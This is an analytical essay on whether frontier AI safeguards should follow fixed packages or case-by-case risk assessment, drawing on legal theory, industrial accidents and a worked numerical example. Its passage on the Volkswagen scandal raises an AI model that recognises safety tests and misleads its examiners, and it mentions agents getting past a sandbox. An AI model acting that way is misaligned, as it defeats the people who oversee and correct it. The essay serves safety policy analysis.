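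A control can also be present and still fail when it is needed. An inspector with a checklist could have ticked off Piper Alpha's permit system, firefighting pumps and fire walls. The permit system was meant to stop staff from using equipment under repair, but the night shift started a pump without knowing that a safety valve was missing from its pipework. Staff had switched the firefighting pumps to manual control to protect divers, and nobody could reach them after the explosion. The fire walls could resist fire but not a blast.

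The same can happen with AI safeguards. OpenAI had a sandbox before the attack on Hugging Face, so an auditor who checked only whether one existed would have marked yes. Testing whether it worked would have been better, but the list would have had to require attackers as capable as the agents. A company that knows the list also knows what the auditor will check. If the auditor samples only public chats to confirm that the filters run, a gap in contractors' chats can last for eleven months.

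Documentation requirements can become a checklist too. The February report could have met every procedural requirement in Anthropic's policy, even though METR found that the report's evidence on automated research did not support its conclusion.

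## When is a fixed package the better choice, and can the two be combined?

Legal scholars have studied this choice for decades under other names. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. The Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated the difference as one of timing. Lawmakers settle what a rule requires before anyone acts. Under a standard, a court or an official decides afterwards whether the conduct was acceptable. In this sense a fixed tier resembles a rule and case-by-case assessment resembles a standard. (The word is awkward here, because engineers and AI companies often call a fixed package a "standard" too.)

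Kaplow's main point is that a rule costs more to write than a standard but less to apply. Lawmakers who write a rule work out in advance what safe conduct is. If they enact a standard, each driver has to work it out before setting off, and a judge has to do so again in court. Rules therefore suit situations that come up often in much the same form. When cases are rare or differ from one another, lawmakers who write a detailed rule spend money on provisions that hardly anyone will use.

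The break-even point is simple to calculate:

number of cases = extra cost of writing the rule ÷ saving each time someone applies it

Suppose a rule takes 1,000 hours to write and 10 hours to apply to each case, while a standard takes 100 hours to write and 100 to apply. The rule takes 900 more hours to write but saves 90 hours per case, so it takes less time overall from the eleventh case on. Only cases that arise while the rule is up to date count, so if officials have to rewrite it every year, it has to make up for the extra writing time within the year.

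Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out how it applies to them. For example, a driver can read the speed limit on a sign but has to guess what speed a judge will consider reasonable.

He also separates how detailed a requirement is from when someone settles its content. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) later set out the two questions side by side. People often complain that rules catch harmless cases and miss dangerous ones. Much of that problem comes from rules being simple, but lawmakers can write more complicated ones, with separate speed limits for fog, lorries and school hours. If a fixed tier treats very different AI systems alike, its drafters could divide it into smaller categories and still fix the controls in advance.

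### Few models, many decisions

Whether fixed rules or case-by-case assessment suits frontier AI better depends on what counts as a case. If each new model is a case, a rule about when a model is dangerous would apply to perhaps a few dozen cases before its tests went out of date, because there are few developers and each releases only a handful of frontier models a year. Those cases also differ greatly. By Kaplow's reasoning, case-by-case assessment is the better choice here.

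The number of decisions is very different for conversations, logins and copies of the weights. Anthropic's contractors had 133 million chats with its models with the filters off, and nobody could have assessed each one individually. An engineer who wants to move a weights file at two in the morning needs to know immediately whether a colleague has to approve it. Fixed controls take less work for decisions like these, which is a second reason, besides engineers' long experience, that security teams still use lists.

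A developer could reuse a table of controls for each kind of deployment much longer than it could reuse a definition of a dangerous model. Models change every few months, but the same kinds of deployment recur, such as a public app, a service for businesses, and access for a few trusted researchers or the developer's own staff.

Kaplow's point about finding out the law matters less here, since frontier developers can afford lawyers to interpret a vague duty. A bigger difference is that a court decides what a legal standard requires, whereas an AI developer usually judges its own case, before it acts. The developer also knows better than any regulator what a safeguard would cost, so it can exaggerate the cost to argue for a weaker one.

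### Principles first, rules later

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) applied similar reasoning to the regulation of frontier AI. They place each requirement separately on a spectrum from flexible principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", to specific rules. They argue that a requirement should be specific only if people understand the risk and know what conduct would reduce it. The case for specific requirements is stronger when legal certainty matters or when companies' interests diverge from the public's, although close oversight can sometimes take the place of detail.

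They worked through nine safety practices from a British government paper, five of which appear here:

| Practice | How specific the requirement should be for now | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Policies that link capabilities to safeguards | Abstract | Experts disagree about which safeguards are adequate |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Abstract | The science is young, and the best way to test differs between models |
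| Security, including model weights | In the middle | National security experts know a lot, but attacks specific to AI are uncertain |
| Reports to government | Quite specific | It is fairly clear what to ask for, and companies have reasons to withhold it |
| Channels for reporting ordinary software flaws | Relatively specific | Established bug bounty programmes offer norms to copy |

Schuett and colleagues also asked who should fill in the details. Legislatures are slowest to revise their work, but voluntary standards bodies can be slow too if they need unanimous consent, and industry may dominate them. A law can therefore stay general while a regulator keeps the details up to date.

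They recommended that governments begin by requiring companies to follow high-level principles, oversee closely how companies comply, and urgently build up expertise of their own. The approach should probably become more rule-based over time. (Their example of rule-based regulation is the American biosafety levels, which is only half right, since only the controls are fixed.)

Regulation can also move from rules towards principles. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to do this in the 1990s, because its detailed rules were burdensome and had not prevented accidents such as Three Mile Island. But Schuett and colleagues note that the US military had developed nuclear technology, so nuclear regulators started out knowing more than the industry. AI regulators are starting out knowing less than the companies developing AI.

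The argument rests on seven stated assumptions, and its supporters concede that someone who disputes them may prefer more rules. Several still look sound, including that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and that companies with billions in revenue can live with legal uncertainty. The most important assumption is that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. This may be true of a regulator with access and expertise, but California's law gives nobody the job of deciding whether a framework is good enough. Legislators there adopted the flexible requirements without the close oversight that was supposed to accompany them, and the 2024 argument does not support doing that.

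Schuett and colleagues place outcome-based regulation closer to principles than to rules because it is less specific than a rule. They group it with management-based regulation, in which the law requires a company to analyse its hazards and write its own plan. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer had separated the two in 2003. They argued that requiring particular equipment works best when firms are alike and the regulator knows what works, while requiring an outcome suits cases where the regulator can measure that outcome at reasonable cost. If firms differ and the outcome is hard to measure, a regulator may do best to require planning.

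Theft of weights is close to the first case for basic controls, such as two-person approval. Resistance to jailbreaks is close to the second, because attackers can test a filter and count their successes. The risk that a model will secretly undermine its developer belongs in the third, because no test yet measures it reliably.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for this reference. Four models in the same tier need protection levels of 3, 5, 6 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. Any shortfall or excess in protection counts as an error, and squaring each error makes large ones matter much more than small ones.

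A fixed tier gives every model the same level. The best level is the average, 5.5, which is off by 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 2.5, so the mean squared error is (6.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 6.25) ÷ 4 = 3.25.

An assessor looks at each model separately but makes mistakes. Some are random, with a standard deviation of 1. She also has a bias, because she tends to approve too little protection. Her average squared error is the square of that standard deviation plus the square of her bias. If she is too lenient by 1 point on average, her error is 1² + 1² = 2, which is lower than the fixed tier's 3.25. If she is too lenient by 2 points, it is 1² + 2² = 5, which is higher. The two approaches tie when 1 + bias² = 3.25, at a bias of 1.5.

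But too little protection is usually worse than too much. If a shortfall is four times as bad as an excess of the same size, the best fixed level f lies between 6 and 8, where three models have too much protection and one has too little. Setting the total excess equal to four times the shortfall gives (f − 3) + (f − 5) + (f − 6) = 4(8 − f), so f = 46 ÷ 7, or about 6.6.

| Approach | Average cost if errors in both directions count equally | Average cost if a shortfall counts four times as much |
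|---|---|---|
| Fixed level of 5.5 | 3.25 | 8.1 |
| Fixed level of 6.6 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| Assessor with no bias | 1 | 2.5 |
| Assessor lenient by 1 | 2 | 7.8 |
| Assessor lenient by 2 | 5 | 20 |

The last column assumes that the assessor's random errors follow a bell curve. An assessor who is lenient by 1 point now does worse than the better fixed level, and the two tie at a bias of only about 0.76 points. A careful assessor could aim about half a point high, which would lower her cost to 1.9. Unequal costs therefore make leniency much more harmful, but they are not an argument against assessment itself.

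Kaplow's distinction between timing and detail also applies here. If the authorities split the tier in two, with level 4 for the models that need 3 and 5 and level 7 for those that need 6 and 8, every model's safeguards are off by one level. The average squared error falls from 3.25 to 1, the same as for the unbiased assessor. This gain depends on putting each model in the right tier, which may be as hard as assessing it individually.

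The example makes both approaches look better than they would in practice. The fixed levels are set with exact knowledge of what the four models need, which nobody who writes a tier has. Needs also change over time. If each model's successor needs one point more, the old level of 5.5 has an error of 4.25, and if the next successors need another point, the error is 7.25. The example also assumes that the assessor makes the same average error with every model, whereas a real one might do well on familiar dangers and badly on a new one.

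Protection is not a single number either, since a model can have excellent security and poor filters, and an average would hide that. The example also ignores the effort of assessing, the time needed to build safeguards, and who put these models in the tier. A penalty that grows with the square of the error may be far too mild when one large error could kill millions of people. Most importantly, the choice between the approaches depends on the assessor's bias, and outsiders who can see that the level is 5.5 cannot see whether that bias is 0.5 or 2.

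### The case for each side

Commercial pressure is the main reason to expect a lenient bias, since a developer that assesses its own model has a product to launch and close competitors. Good evidence on such pressure comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported on a two-year experiment there. For some of the plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. The randomly assigned auditors falsely reported far fewer plants as meeting the limit, and the plants they audited went on to pollute less.

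Supporters of case-by-case assessment can cite the same experiment. The pollution limit was a fixed number, and auditors still misreported compliance with it, so fixing the requirement did not remove the pressure. Choosing and paying auditors independently did much more to reduce misreporting. In AI, a costly fixed package can add to the pressure by giving a company a reason not to declare that a threshold has been crossed. GovAI reports this as one of the justifications for Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

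This reply is reasonable, but it does not make the two equally easy to check. The people who repeated the measurements in Gujarat could catch a false reading because there was a correct one. If an assessor is a little too generous at each step of a written argument, there may be nothing to measure again. Independent assessors would help, but a company would also have to accept their verdict.

Competition can also lead a company to relax its own rules. GovAI points to a footnote in earlier versions of Anthropic's policy, which said the company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. GovAI had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, and preferred that the company admit this openly rather than make a promise it would not keep. This is a fair argument about voluntary rules, but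 it doesn't apply to a law that binds every developer.

Fixed packages also help when companies want to restrain one another. A developer that promises to match its competitors' safeguards has to know what they are, and it can compare lists far more easily than confidential arguments. But rivals could agree on a list they all find easy to meet, so a regulator, or at least someone other than the companies, would have to set the minimum.

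The best argument for assessment is that lists go out of date, even in security, where they work best. For years, security checklists required staff to change their passwords every few months. In 2017 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology advised organisations to drop this requirement because it made them less safe, as people responded by choosing weak passwords and changing them in predictable ways.

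Defenders of lists can answer that an authority can revise a list, or give each item an expiry date after which someone must justify it again. Case-by-case assessments also become outdated. A convincing assessment of one model is weak evidence about its successor, which is why Anthropic has to publish a new analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Both approaches need a fixed date for review. But a bad item on a common list affects everyone who uses the list, whereas a company's bad assessment may harm only its own users.

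Assessment can also catch dangers that a list's writers did not foresee, as it did when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A company using a fixed package can still look further, but people who have completed every required item may feel they have finished, and managers may not see why they should pay for more.

Fixed tiers give some models more protection than they need, but dividing the tiers more finely removes some of the excess, as WHO's different recommendations for testing and growing the COVID-19 virus did. A stronger objection is that tiers can lead a security team to spend a month on a control that does not matter for its model when it could have worked on one that does.

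### Four ways to combine them

#### A floor with tailored additions

The two approaches can be combined by having everyone apply a minimum package and using a risk assessment to decide what to add. WHO's core requirements for laboratories work this way, and Anthropic treats its ASL-3 protections as a minimum for both of its weapons thresholds. For novel weapons, it promises protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses.

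A floor limits the damage a lenient assessor can do. In the worked example, leaving out random error, an assessor who is lenient by 2 would choose 1, 3, 4 and 6, for an average squared error of 4. A floor of 5 raises the first three to 5, and the error falls to 2.25. But the first model needs only 3, so the floor would give even a perfect assessor an average squared error of 1 instead of zero. That seems acceptable if nobody can tell whether an assessor is lenient.

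A fixed minimum fails if it becomes the most that companies do. A company short of time can meet it and write a thin assessment explaining why nothing more is necessary, and an inspector who has seen every required item may not look further. The minimum also fails if it includes only measures that suit every possible use, because the result may be too weak for any dangerous use.

#### A default package with reviewed departures

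The two approaches can be combined by having everyone apply a full package unless they give a written reason for leaving something out and a reviewer accepts it. The EU code similarly lets a company replace a security measure with an equivalent one.

A fixed package that allows case-by-case departures fails when the departures become routine. In 1985, after damage to the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets, NASA imposed a constraint that should have blocked further launches until engineers resolved the problem. A manager then waived it for each flight, including Challenger's last in January 1986, when a seal failed and seven people died. A reviewer who sees one request at a time can miss this pattern. Publishing the number of departures and giving each an expiry date would make the pattern easier to see.

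The people who use the default will also mostly report that it is too strict, so somebody has to look for cases in which it is too weak. For instance, a lenient assessor in the worked example would think that the model needing 8 needs only 6. If the default is 5.5, she sees little reason to ask for a change, and the model stays badly underprotected.

#### Fixed outcomes with free means

The authority specifies the result companies must achieve and lets them choose how. The weak point of this approach is Coglianese and Lazer's condition that someone can measure the result.

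The Volkswagen emissions scandal, which Schuett and colleagues cite as an example of a company gaming rules, involved a rule that fixed an outcome. Regulators limited how much pollution a car could emit in a test and left the engineering to the manufacturer. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the test and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. An AI model that recognises a safety test could mislead its examiners in a similar way, possibly without anyone at the company intending it.

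An outcome can also be too vague to test before harm occurs. In 1991 New Zealand replaced detailed building rules with a code that specified what buildings had to achieve, such as keeping water out. Over the following decade builders put up thousands of homes whose cladding let in rain and trapped it, and the timber frames rotted. In 2003 the political scientist Peter May attributed the failure partly to weak accountability. Anthropic's recommendation that small teams should not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" is similarly hard to test, since the definitive evidence would be a catastrophe. A more useful outcome would be one that attackers can test beforehand, such as how many hours skilled people need to get past a filter.

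#### A fixed procedure with free content

The authority decides who must assess the risk, when, and under which headings, but not what they must conclude. American rules for meat and poultry plants work this way, requiring each plant to identify its own hazards and write a plan for controlling them. Anthropic's Risk Reports also have required contents, including whether the company believes the benefits justify the remaining risk.

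The procedure can be stricter for weaker kinds of argument. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve a report. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other developers' models already pose much of the risk, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. Anthropic evidently saw that this argument is tempting because almost any company can make it.

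A report can be complete and still contain a poor argument, as METR found when it reviewed the February report. Anthropic's yearly check of its procedures would not necessarily catch this. Letting a reviewer send the report back would address the problem more directly than adding headings.

### One model, three groups of users

Suppose a developer has a model that could significantly help people with basic training make biological weapons, and wants to offer it to the public, to vetted biologists who work on vaccines, and to its own staff. The table shows how the first two combinations might apply. The floor is to log all use, require two people to approve any access to the weights, and be able to shut off an account quickly. The default package adds filters on weapons topics, a bug bounty, and extra checks on new accounts.

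| Users | Floor with tailored additions | Default package with reviewed departures |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Add filters, a bug bounty and checks on new accounts | The whole package, with no departures |
| Vetted biologists | Add identity checks, confirmation from the employer, and expert review of a sample of conversations | Remove filters only for the topics in an approved project; require identity checks instead; end the permission after six months |
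| The developer's own staff | Add limits on outgoing data, monitoring of AI agents, and a short list of people who may use unfiltered versions | Keep the filters except for named safety testers; drop the checks on new accounts; add monitoring if someone asks for it |

For public access, the two methods lead to nearly the same controls, because any competent assessor would choose filters when millions of strangers can try anything.

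For the biologists, the floor and the default give similar results but put the burden of proof on different people. The floor cannot include filters, because they would block answers the researchers need, so an assessor has to decide which protections to add. Under the default, the filters stay on until the researchers obtain an exemption. A default therefore works only if reviewers are quick. If the review takes a month, some researchers will borrow a colleague's account or switch to a rival's model with weaker filters, and the developer will know less about what they are doing.

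A developer's staff can pose a risk even though they are few and known to the company, because some can use versions of the model without filters and a few could alter the model itself. Anthropic acknowledges this risk for its most capable class of models. It recommends that the industry ensure even malicious insiders with the highest access get no significant help towards catastrophic harm, and it expects this to take controls that restrict everyone, including the chief executive. A default package written for the public would contain few of these controls. Assessing staff separately, as the floor method requires, is more likely to reveal what is missing.

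The default works better than the floor when a developer overlooks a group of users. If the developer hires contractors and nobody assesses their access, the floor leaves them with logging but no filters. Under the default, the filters stay on until someone asks to turn them off, and that request makes a reviewer aware of the contractors.
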